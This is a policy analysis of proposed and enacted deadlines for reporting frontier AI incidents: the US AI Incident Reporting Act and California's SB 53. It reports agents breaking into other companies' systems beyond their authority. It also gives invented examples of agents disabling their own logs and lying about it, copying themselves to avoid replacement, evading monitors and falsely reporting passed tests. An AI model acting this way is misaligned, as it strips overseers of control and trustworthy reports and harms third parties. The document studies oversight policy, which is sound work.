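# Seven-day reporting deadlines for serious frontier AI incidents

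## What a reporting deadline consists of

An incident reporting deadline is the time a law gives a company to tell a government that something has gone seriously wrong. Nuclear plants, airlines and drug makers have worked under reporting rules for decades, but such rules are new for AI developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted a duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and the deadlines now enacted or proposed range from 24 hours, where someone's life is in imminent danger, to 15 days. The seven-day deadline comes from the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that is not yet law.

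These rules target frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several US laws set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, uses the same threshold, and a company that trains a model past it becomes a "frontier developer" and must report incidents.

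Outsiders see little of what frontier models do. Developers hold the logs and often run their strongest models internally before anyone else can use them, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The victim of an intrusion sees only what happens on its own systems. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The public learned whose agent it was five days later, from OpenAI.

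GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) lists how the public found out about recent incidents: developers and breached companies announced them, or independent researchers and government evaluators discovered them. The list doesn't include mandatory reports, which GovAI takes as a sign of gaps in existing laws. A regulator can receive a report without publishing it, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But there is other evidence that voluntary announcements are incomplete. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the criminologists' term "dark figure", meaning offences that are never recorded, to misbehaving AI agents. A dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known activity of this kind from May back to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025, which is earlier than any incident a developer had disclosed.

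### The parts of a reporting duty

A deadline is one part of a reporting law, and it has very little effect until the law settles several other things. Wei and Heim sort reporting systems along seven dimensions, including the policy goal, the type of incident and what happens after a report arrives, but not the time limit.

A reporting rule has to specify who must report. With a threshold based on the number of training operations, a company can work out for itself whether it is covered. The seven-day bill would instead have the Secretary of Commerce designate models and developers by regulation. Either way, the duty falls on the developer alone. Older industries collect reports from more people because different people know different parts of what happened. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, dispatchers, technicians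 and others.

The law also has to define which incidents companies must report. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that an overly broad definition produces so many reports that the serious ones get lost. It also warns that companies will each interpret a vague definition differently, so the results can't be compared. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

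A reporting deadline needs a named recipient. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The recipient also needs the means to act on reports. Arnold and Llerena worry about reports sitting in a state agency with limited authority, where society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

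The existing state laws require reports to include little more than the date of the event and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would also want reports to cover how hard it was for the model to get out of its test environment, how long the developer took to notice, whether earlier incidents should have served as a warning, and whether any of the harm is still going on. After the report arrives, the recipient might share the lessons with other companies, publish them, carry out an audit or take regulatory action. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond.

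Then there is the penalty. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, is the usual model: 72 hours to report a data breach, a named authority to report it to, and fines for failing to do so. AI rules seldom have the full set. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions that state both a reporting period and a consequence for missing it, and two of the three originate in the EU. California's law does have a penalty, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

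The last part is protection for the company that reports. A candid report lays out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly this information. A safe harbour, such as a bar on using the report against the company, is meant to remove that reason for saying as little as possible. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals conflict in design: fines deter the people whose candour the learning depends on.

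Aviation is the standard counterexample. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's rules on aviation incidents, which combine a legal duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because aviation's "just culture" mainly protects individual pilots, controllers and mechanics from punishment for honest mistakes. An AI reporting law puts the duty on a corporation, and protecting a corporation from punishment for whatever it reports would give it a more valuable protection than those individuals receive.

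### Four dates and one deadline

That leaves the trigger, which is the state of knowledge that starts the clock, and the reporting window, which is the time between the trigger and the moment the first report is due. It's easy to assume that a seven-day window means the government hears about an incident within a week. It doesn't. Here is an invented case with four dates in it:

| Date | What happens | Example |
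| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | An AI agent under test gets into another company's server | 1 March |
| Detection | An engineer at the developer notices odd traffic in the logs | 20 March |
| Trigger | The developer has enough evidence to believe the event is reportable | 10 April |
| Report | The first report reaches the regulator | 17 April |

This developer has complied with a seven-day deadline, yet the regulator learns of the break-in 47 days after it happened and 28 days after an employee first saw signs of it. The deadline limits only the time between the trigger and the report. If the legislature had chosen 72 hours, the report would have arrived four days sooner.

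In real cases, too, most of the delay can come before detection, a period that no reporting window covers. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the company contacted the police in early October.

Better monitoring shortens the gap between event and detection, but automated monitoring alone is not enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

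The time between detecting an incident and starting the clock depends on how the law words the trigger. If the clock starts when a company "knows" that a reportable event has occurred, the company can investigate for weeks before it knows this in the required sense. The seven-day bill adds "reasonably believes" as an alternative, which should start the clock earlier, although people can argue about what was reasonable. The rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, is among the more permissive because a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident only once the company itself has determined that the incident is material to investors.

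A demanding definition of an incident can also lengthen a short deadline without changing the number in the statute. Suppose a law covers deception by a model only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether an event qualifies, and until then it can say that the reporting period has not begun. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce that information, so the law shouldn't make it a condition of reporting.

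A regulator can at least see the earlier gaps if the report must include the dates. The European Commission's reporting template has separate fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when the provider detected it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the template doesn't define these terms, so an "end date" could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. None of the three is the trigger date, which a regulator would need to check whether the report was on time.

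The unit of time can matter as much as the number. The SEC gives companies four business days, which exclude weekends and public holidays. A company that makes its determination on a Thursday has until the following Wednesday, or until the next Thursday if the Monday is a holiday. A 72-hour clock that starts at six on a Friday evening runs out at six on Monday evening, and most of that time falls on the weekend. The seven-day bill uses only the word "days", which on the ordinary reading means calendar days.

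### First reports and later ones

One objection to a deadline of a few days is that complicated failures take longer to understand. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines are often set on the unstated assumption that the company has already finished its root-cause analysis. This leads either to premature, unreliable reports or to an unrealistic burden on the people writing them.

Most regimes deal with this by splitting the report. An initial report is due within the window and may be incomplete, and supplemental reports add or correct facts later. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the listed contents only "to the extent known at the time of submission". Under the Commission's template, the initial report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the definitive one. Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare notice of the incident when fast reporting would hinder efforts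 to contain the damage, with a fuller account after the event is over.

This answers much of the Forum's objection but creates a smaller problem. Sidhu and colleagues point out that open-ended questions with little guidance can produce first reports with nothing useful in them. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a first report should separate observations from inferences, rank the competing explanations, give a confidence level for each conclusion and list the evidence still missing. A developer could write, for example, that a model's behaviour was consistent with evading its monitors, but that nobody had yet established whether the behaviour was intentional. OpenAI has since accepted, in its apology to Australia, that in that case it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation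 to end.

### Harm and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses because it requires harm to have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run outside government, includes them.

Whether an event is an incident or a near miss depends on the definition used. In October 2026 three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Such an event counts as an incident even if it affects no one outside the company. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an agent breaks out of its test environment but does no damage, the event is therefore an incident under the federal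 guidance, a near miss in Wei and Heim's scheme, and probably neither under a law that requires harm.

The most direct argument for reporting near misses comes from Arnold and Llerena, who argue that if a law covers only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government will receive reports only of events it would have heard about anyway. *Deviant Machines* makes a statistical argument for counting both the cases that safeguards contained and those they did not, because nobody can say how often the safeguards work without both numbers.

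The Frontier Model Forum, however, holds that voluntary channels suit near misses better, and that a broad mandatory trigger could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Sidhu and colleagues also expect a wider duty to create more work for companies and authorities, particularly if officials have to review each report by hand. The concern about volume seems right, but voluntary reporting lets developers choose which near misses others hear about, which is the problem reporting laws exist to address. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a compromise in which firms that voluntarily disclose near misses receive liability protection or regulatory credit.

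### Telling the government and telling the public

A report to a regulator is usually confidential, at least at first. Public disclosure is separate, and a deadline for one doesn't apply to the other. The SEC's rule requires public disclosure because its purpose is to inform investors. The AI laws mostly require reports to an agency, which can then warn other companies about a software flaw without telling attackers where to find it. But outside experts can't examine a confidential report, and Arnold and Llerena credit such experts with much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face break-in.

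No general US federal law requires either kind of report about dangerous AI behaviour. Fischer and Presta confirmed on 30 November 2026 that no federal statute clearly obliges companies to report when their agents break out of their limits. Existing reporting rules were written for other purposes. Merken and Scarcella list the SEC rule, the data-breach laws of all 50 states and federal rules for industries such as healthcare and finance. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach and no effect on investors or consumers.

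Bills in Congress would change this, but they have moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July 2026. In October, the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but the guidance federal agencies published a few days later is voluntary.

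## Seven days under the AI Incident Reporting Act

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) on 25 June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in became public. If the bill became law, the Secretary of Commerce would write regulations defining which companies it covers. The Secretary would also set the reporting deadline, which could be no longer than seven days.

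The bill followed government action that affected access to Anthropic's latest models. Reuters, as summarised in PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), reported that the episode had highlighted the lack of a formal federal framework for disclosing critical AI incidents. Rep. Nathaniel Moran argued more generally, in his office's press release *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, that the government needs information about such incidents to act quickly when an advanced system goes wrong, and that it has had no clear and formal way to get it. Merken and Scarcella quote the sponsor of an unnamed federal bill, probably this one, calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".

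On 4 June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had already released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also included reports to Commerce. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, that draft would have overridden state and local law on AI model development for three years. Moran told Reuters that his bill was more targeted and might win bipartisan support and become law sooner. Moran's bill has no clause overriding state AI laws, so it avoids one of the main fights in Congress over AI. But a developer could have to report the same event to both Commerce and a state.

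### Which developers the Secretary would designate

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set thresholds and designate the models and developers that meet them. If the President signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the regulations would be due on 30 June. The Secretary would have to consult other agencies, AI developers, academics and security experts, as appropriate. The thresholds could be based on capability or another criterion, such as the amount of computation used in training, as long as they identify models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety.

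The bill could also cover companies that never trained a model from scratch. A company that fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it further for its own purposes, becomes a covered developer if the Secretary determines that the change took the model over a threshold. If a small security firm trained a freely available model to write attack code, for example, a rule based only on the number of training operations might miss the firm, but the Secretary could cover it under this bill.

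The bill is less clear about new models. It defines a covered model as one that the Secretary has designated. If the regulations list models by name, a new model isn't covered until the Secretary adds it, which might take longer than the months the developer spends running it internally. If the regulations instead designate every model that meets a stated test, the duty applies as soon as a new model meets it. The text seems to allow both approaches, and the second would work much better. The bill also has no fallback if the Secretary misses the 180-day date, so nobody has to report anything until the Secretary designates models.

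### How the clock works

The seven days start when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, which requires actual knowledge or belief. Many laws also cover what a company "should have known", which includes problems it would have found if it had looked. This bill doesn't, so a developer that keeps poor logs and notices nothing faces no deadline. That is a real weakness because much of the delay in actual cases comes before detection.

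The text also leaves open whose belief starts the seven days. An engineer might be convinced on Monday that an agent tried to disable its monitor, while the company's lawyers don't agree until Friday. The developer would probably count from Friday and a regulator from Monday. The compliance guidelines that the Secretary must issue within the same 180 days would be a natural place to settle this.

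Once the reporting period starts, the developer must file an initial report within the time the Secretary considers appropriate, up to seven days. The Secretary could choose 24 hours, for example, or 72 hours, as in New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act. Nothing in the text appears to prevent the Secretary from setting different deadlines for different kinds of activity, such as one day for stolen weights and seven for a worrying test result.

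The Secretary must also require "expedited reporting" of anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill sets no deadline for it. A week is too long to wait if thieves are copying a model's weights out of a data centre. Until the Secretary wrote a rule setting a shorter deadline, though, the seven-day limit would apply even to emergencies like this.

### The seven categories

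The bill calls the things that a developer must report "reportable activity", and lists seven categories of it. The examples below are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (A) Evading control | Behaviour expressing an attempt to evade oversight, deceive operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access | A coding agent switches off the log of its own commands and tells the engineer that logging is on |
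| (B) Model weights | Theft, unauthorised access, credible attempts at theft, or a model trying to move weights without permission | A contractor copies a model's weights to a private storage account |
| (C) Cyber capability | Ability to enable or speed up attacks on important software or infrastructure, at a level that could pose serious risks | A model finds four unknown flaws in a common operating system and links them into a working attack |
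| (D) Automated AI research | Evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up or automate the development of advanced AI | An agent assigned to tidy up some training code redesigns the training method and halves its cost |
| (E) Weapons capability | Ability to help people towards chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them | In a trial, novices with access to the model complete steps towards a nerve agent that novices without it can't |
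| (F) Lucky escapes | A serious event of the kinds above that was reasonably likely, and that only luck or outsiders prevented | A courier loses an unencrypted disk of weights, and the finder wipes it without opening a file |
| (G) Additions | Anything else related to serious harm that the Secretary adds by rule | The Secretary adds large-scale impersonation of emergency services |

Category (A) is the broadest. It covers attempts and has no minimum level of seriousness, whereas (C), (D), (E) and (F) all require some serious risk or implication for national security or public safety. If a model tries a password nobody gave it and fails, the attempt is arguably reportable. The federal guidance on control incidents excludes minor actions and failed attempts. As Hoefer explains, it also excludes cases where the main cause is an adversary directing the agent, for example through a prompt injection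 (text planted where the model will read it and follow it as an instruction). Category (A) has no such exception, though a developer could argue that a model tricked this way wasn't "attempting" anything.

Developers would also have to decide what a model was trying to do. An agent that reports that all its tests passed when three failed may have been deceiving its operator or may have misread the output. The odd phrase "behavior expressing that the model is attempting" seems intended to avoid this problem by relying on outward signs. On that reading, a developer wouldn't need to establish intent before reporting. It might be enough that the model's written reasoning included a plan to avoid a monitor.

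The drafting of (B) is rougher. It covers an attempted theft of weights only if the developer reasonably assesses that there was "a credible prospect of obtaining" them, which sensibly excludes hopeless phishing emails, but the sentence doesn't mention the thief who had this prospect. The category also covers a model that tries to help transfer weights "outside of a testing environment", which could describe where the weights are going or where the model is when it makes the attempt. If a model inside a test tries to send its weights to the open internet, the developer must report this under (B) on the first reading but not on the second.

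Read strictly, the word "unprompted" in (D) would exclude most AI research done by models, because they usually do it when somebody tells them to. The category would not cover a developer that instructs a thousand agents to design its next model, however fast they work, but it would cover one agent that did a little of the same work on its own initiative. Moran's press release describes the category as evidence that a model can "autonomously accelerate" the development of more powerful AI, which suggests a looser meaning, that the model works without step-by-step direction. The Secretary could adopt that meaning in guidelines, and without it the category would miss most of what it seems intended to cover.

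Category (F) covers near misses, but the word "only" excludes any in which the developer's own safeguards helped prevent the harm, even slightly. If the courier's disk had been encrypted, for example, (F) would not apply. This exclusion reduces the number of reports, but it also leaves out incidents that safeguards contained, which *Deviant Machines* recommends counting alongside the failures. Category (A) covers some of these, since an escape attempt is reportable even when safeguards stop it.

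None of the first six categories applies just because a model caused serious harm. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital follows its instructions but shuts down the wrong equipment by mistake, and a patient dies. The developer would have nothing to report under (A) to (F), because the model did not evade anyone, no one stole its weights, and it revealed no dangerous capability. Yet most people would probably think first of an accident like this when they heard "AI incident". The Secretary could use (G) to fill the gap, but only through rulemaking.

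### Behaviour in tests

Developers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour in their models, and a duty to report every success would punish the companies that test most. Category (A) therefore excludes some behaviour that appears in evaluations. The exclusion has several conditions, and a developer has to meet all of them:

1. The evaluation alone drew out the behaviour.
2. Its designers meant it to draw out behaviour of that kind.
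3. The model is not in production deployment.
4. The behaviour is not indicative of what the model would do in deployment.

Suppose testers want to see whether an unreleased model will copy itself. They tell it that engineers will replace it tomorrow, and they leave a spare server within its reach. The model copies itself to the server. The developer doesn't have to report this if the scenario was so contrived that the result has no bearing on normal use. The exclusion doesn't apply if the model had also copied itself during ordinary work the week before, because then the evaluation wasn't the sole cause. It also doesn't apply if the model copied itself during a hacking exercise, because the testers didn't design that exercise to elicit self-copying.

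The third condition depends on the meaning of "production deployment", which the bill does not define. A model that thousands of the developer's own staff use every day may or may not count as in production. It is also unclear how the condition applies when a model is already on sale but testers use a separate copy in a sealed environment. The condition could refer to the copy or to the model in general. The second, stricter reading would make most alarming test results on released models reportable.

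The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Testers run these evaluations to find out how a model would behave in deployment, so a bad result on a good test indicates such behaviour and the developer must report it. The exclusion is therefore most useful for tests that were too artificial to reveal much. The drafters may well have wanted this, but it gives developers a reason to describe their own evaluations as unrealistic. Developers would also have a week to take a position on a question that researchers can argue about for months.

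The exclusion applies only to category (A), so a developer that discovers a dangerous cyber or weapons capability in a test has to report it. Developers would normally discover such capabilities in tests.

### When a capability "occurs"

The seven-day period for (C) and (E) starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability, unlike a break-in, doesn't occur at a particular time.

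Suppose a new model solves six of ten tasks in a hacking test on 3 May. A second team gives it better tools, and on 10 May it solves nine. On 24 May an expert panel concludes that the model could seriously threaten infrastructure. The model itself may not have changed in those three weeks, but the report was due on 10 May, 17 May or 31 May, depending on which of these findings gave the developer a reasonable belief.

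The bill's list of report contents refers to an "incident, behavior, or capability" and requires the date, or approximate period, when the developer "discovered the relevant information". The most sensible reading is therefore that the seven days start when the developer reasonably believes that the model has the capability, whenever the model acquired it. That date is still uncertain, because the bill describes the capability in terms such as a "level of sophistication that could pose serious risks". The word "could" makes the start date earlier, perhaps as early as the first worrying result. A developer that preferred a later date could keep commissioning tests. The Secretary could remove much of the doubt by starting the seven days at an event with a clear date, such as the completion of a specified test.

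The Act is also somewhat circular, because the capability that gets a model designated may be the same one its developer has to report. When setting the thresholds for designation, the Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model can engage in reportable activity or presents a significant risk of it. On the day the regulations took effect, developers might have to tell Commerce within a week about abilities that Commerce had just relied on to designate their models. Each new frontier model would probably be at least as capable as the last and need its own report, which makes the requirement closer to registering dangerous models than to reporting incidents.

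It isn't obvious what a seven-day deadline achieves here, either. The bill doesn't require a developer to delay a release until Commerce has received or read the report. Under the bill, a company could discover a weapons capability on Monday, release the model on Wednesday and report the capability the following Monday. According to PYMNTS, the Trump administration announced plans in June 2026 to expand voluntary federal testing of advanced models before release. That testing might give the government the same information sooner for the models it covers.

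### Detailed but incomplete

The bill requires "a detailed description of the activity" within the seven days. It also accepts incomplete reports, and it directs the Secretary to write rules that let companies report on time even when they don't have all the facts. These provisions are consistent if "detailed" refers to the facts the developer has. A company could then give a detailed description before finishing its investigation. For example, it could report that an agent used another team's credentials at 02:14 to open a restricted code library, that the logs cover the next six hours, and that nobody yet knows whether the agent copied anything.

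However, the instruction about incomplete facts is addressed to the Secretary, who must follow it "to the maximum extent practicable". Developers can't use it as a defence. A company that filed two vague sentences on day seven could still be violating the duty to give details, though its good-faith effort might reduce the fine.

Besides the description and the discovery date, a report must cover any known or suspected attacker, vulnerability, safeguard failure or other cause, and any suspected implications for national security or public safety. It doesn't have to give the date of the event itself. A careful developer would include that date in the description anyway, but unless the Secretary required it, a report could comply without showing how long the problem went unnoticed.

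Supplemental reports must also cover the steps the company is taking to reduce the risk. These reports have no deadline, and the bill doesn't require a final report or an investigation of the cause. The Secretary can issue subpoenas and conduct investigations, even outside the United States, but the bill grants these powers to enforce the reporting duty. The bill is open to GovAI's general criticism that current reporting regimes do not reliably ensure independent investigation of incidents, so the same failure can recur at another company.

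### What Congress would hear

When a report involves an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary must inform ten members of Congress within 48 hours of receiving it. They are the Speaker, the House minority leader, both Senate leaders and the chairs of six committees. The senior minority member of each committee is not on the list, so the minority party would hear of the risk only through its two leaders.

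The 48 hours start when Commerce receives the report. If the Secretary had not yet set an expedited period and a developer took the full seven days to report an urgent incident, Congress could wait nine days from the trigger.

The 30-day limit for less urgent matters seems to contain a drafting error. It applies to reports "submitted under paragraph (2)", which in that subsection covers supplemental reports. Read literally, the provision would require the Secretary to tell Congress about every update to a non-urgent incident but would set no deadline for telling it about the incident itself. The drafters may have meant paragraph (2) of the previous subsection, which lists the reportable activities.

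The press release from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran also says that reports reaching Congress within 48 hours would include evidence that a model can autonomously improve itself. The text has no such rule. Such a report would qualify only if it also presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

### Fines and protections

The Secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million for a violation, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Each day of a continuing violation is a separate offence, so a report filed 30 days late could in principle lead to $60 million in fines. The Secretary must consider, among other things, how serious the violation was, how culpable the developer was and whether it tried in good faith to comply. The bill has no criminal penalties.

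A single $2 million fine is small for a large developer, so most of the deterrent comes from the fine accumulating daily. But this accumulation can also discourage late reporting. A company that discovers it missed a deadline two months ago faces a large possible fine if it reports the incident, and none if nobody ever finds out. Staying silent is risky if the incident left traces on someone else's servers, but it might be in the company's interest if the incident happened entirely inside the company.

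Developers that report would get broad protection in return. Reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and filing one would not waive trade secrets or lawyer-client privilege. Courts and agencies could not use a report against the company that filed it, or use any material the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it.

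The words "sole purpose" limit this protection a good deal. A plaintiff can't obtain a chronology that a company's lawyers write for Commerce. But if an engineer messages a colleague on the night of the incident that the monitor has been broken since April, the plaintiff can demand that message in the ordinary way, because it existed before the report. An internal investigation meant both to repair the system and to inform Commerce probably falls outside the protection too.

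The Act also makes three express exceptions. The government may use a report to prevent, mitigate, or respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The Secretary may use a report to enforce the reporting duty. Anyone may still use information obtained independently of the report to establish liability for the underlying incident.

The exception for risks is hard to reconcile with the ban on using reports to regulate. Suppose a report shows that a common method of confining agents doesn't work, and an agency with the power to prohibit the method wants to do so. The prohibition would prevent a risk, which the exception allows, but it would also regulate the company that reported the problem, which the ban forbids. The text doesn't specify which provision prevails. If the ban did, reporting a failure would give a company some immunity from the rules that the failure showed to be necessary.

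Commerce may pass reports to other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, and the same restrictions apply to the agencies that receive them. The FBI could use a report to pursue a hacker who stole a model's weights, but not to build a case against the developer they were stolen from. The bill doesn't require Commerce to publish anything or warn other developers, nor does it require a developer whose agent broke into another company to tell that company.

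### Support, the choice of seven, and the bill's status

Two advocacy groups endorsed the bill in the press release. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that leaders need to identify risks before incidents grow into bigger threats. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, welcomed a bill that would give the government a view of dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate". Beall was more guarded with Reuters, acknowledging that no AI legislation had had much of a chance but citing "a growing demand from the public to see some action".

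Published criticism of this bill in particular is hard to find, probably more because it has received little attention than because people agree on its merits. A week earlier, another group of House members had proposed a milder bill, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop a programme for voluntary reports of AI flaws.

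Moran has given no public reason for choosing seven days. The bill has no findings section, and neither the press release nor the news coverage explains the number. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act allowed 15 days, and its successor, the FRONTIER Act, cut the period to 72 hours. Moran's deadline falls between the two. The choice matters less than it appears to, because the Secretary could shorten the deadline to 72 hours under his bill without going back to Congress.

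A month after introducing the AI Incident Reporting Act, and days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Moran joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), this second bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The reporting bill includes no such power, so if Commerce learned that a model was out of control, it would have to rely on another law to act.

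The U.S. House of Representatives referred the reporting bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day Moran introduced it. Two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, became cosponsors in late August, but no other Republican had joined Moran. The House had held no recorded vote on the bill by then, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. As of early December 2026, it is still a proposal. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Moran or another member would have to reintroduce it.

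## Fifteen days under California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. It was the first law of its kind in the United States. The deadline is about twice as long as the Moran bill would allow. The main difference, though, is that developers have to report three of the four kinds of incident in the California law only after harm has occurred.

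### From 72 hours to 15 days

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, submit to third-party audits, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis for legislators, quotes the veto message, in which Newsom agreed that the state needed safety rules but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

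Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *California unveils landmark AI policy blueprint*, lists "adverse event reporting" among the report's recommendations. The term comes from medicine, where it means collecting reports of harm from products already in use. Wiener used SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law.

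The July draft of SB 53 already had the 15-day deadline, five times as long as SB 1047's, and the deadline didn't change after that. The definition of a critical safety incident did:

| Kind of incident | Draft of July 2025 | Final law | Death or injury needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or removal | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
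| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | The same | No, because property damage can be enough |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Deceptive model | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Only if the manner of the deception also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

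The committee's second analysis, from September 2025 and also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), lists these changes among several meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, but Anthropic supported it.

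The change to the first category probably matters most. The July draft required a developer to report finding a stranger copying its model's weights, while the final law requires a report only if the theft leads to a death or an injury. The narrower version is defensible because a company and a regulator can usually agree on whether somebody died, and a state office doesn't have to read about every suspicious login. But reports of stolen weights are most useful before anyone has used the weights.

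### What counts as a catastrophe

The second and fourth categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The final law is broader on this point than the July draft, which set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

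The model also has to contribute in one of three ways. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can evade the control of its developer or user. Or it can act, "with no meaningful human oversight", in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An attack on a power grid in which a gang directs the model and approves each step therefore seems to fall outside the definition. The July draft would have included that attack, since it covered models that "assist in a cyberattack".

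It isn't clear how much harm an incident must cause to fall into the second category. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but only 12 people die. The developer could argue that the catastrophe never materialised. A regulator could answer that the category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and sets no minimum for that harm. The regulator's reading seems to me better policy, but the developer's fits the wording at least as well.

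Only the fourth category can apply before any harm occurs. It has the demanding condition that Arnold and Llerena criticised, and it covers only deception of the developer. If an agent breaks into another company's server without trying to hide this from its own developer, the category doesn't apply, however bad the break-in was. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded OpenAI's Hugging Face incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

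### The exception for tests

SB 53 exempts testing only in its clause on deceptive models, which covers behavior "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." A common summary of the law wrongly extends this exemption to everything that happens in testing. If an agent in a hacking exercise escapes onto a hospital's network and a patient is injured as a result, the developer has to report a loss of control, even though the incident began as a test.

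The exception also covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If testers build a scenario to see whether a model will lie about disabling its monitor, the lie isn't reportable, but the exception doesn't apply if the model tells the same lie during an ordinary coding test. However, this is the only condition on California's exception, while the Moran bill has four. A developer in California doesn't have to show that the model would behave differently in normal use.

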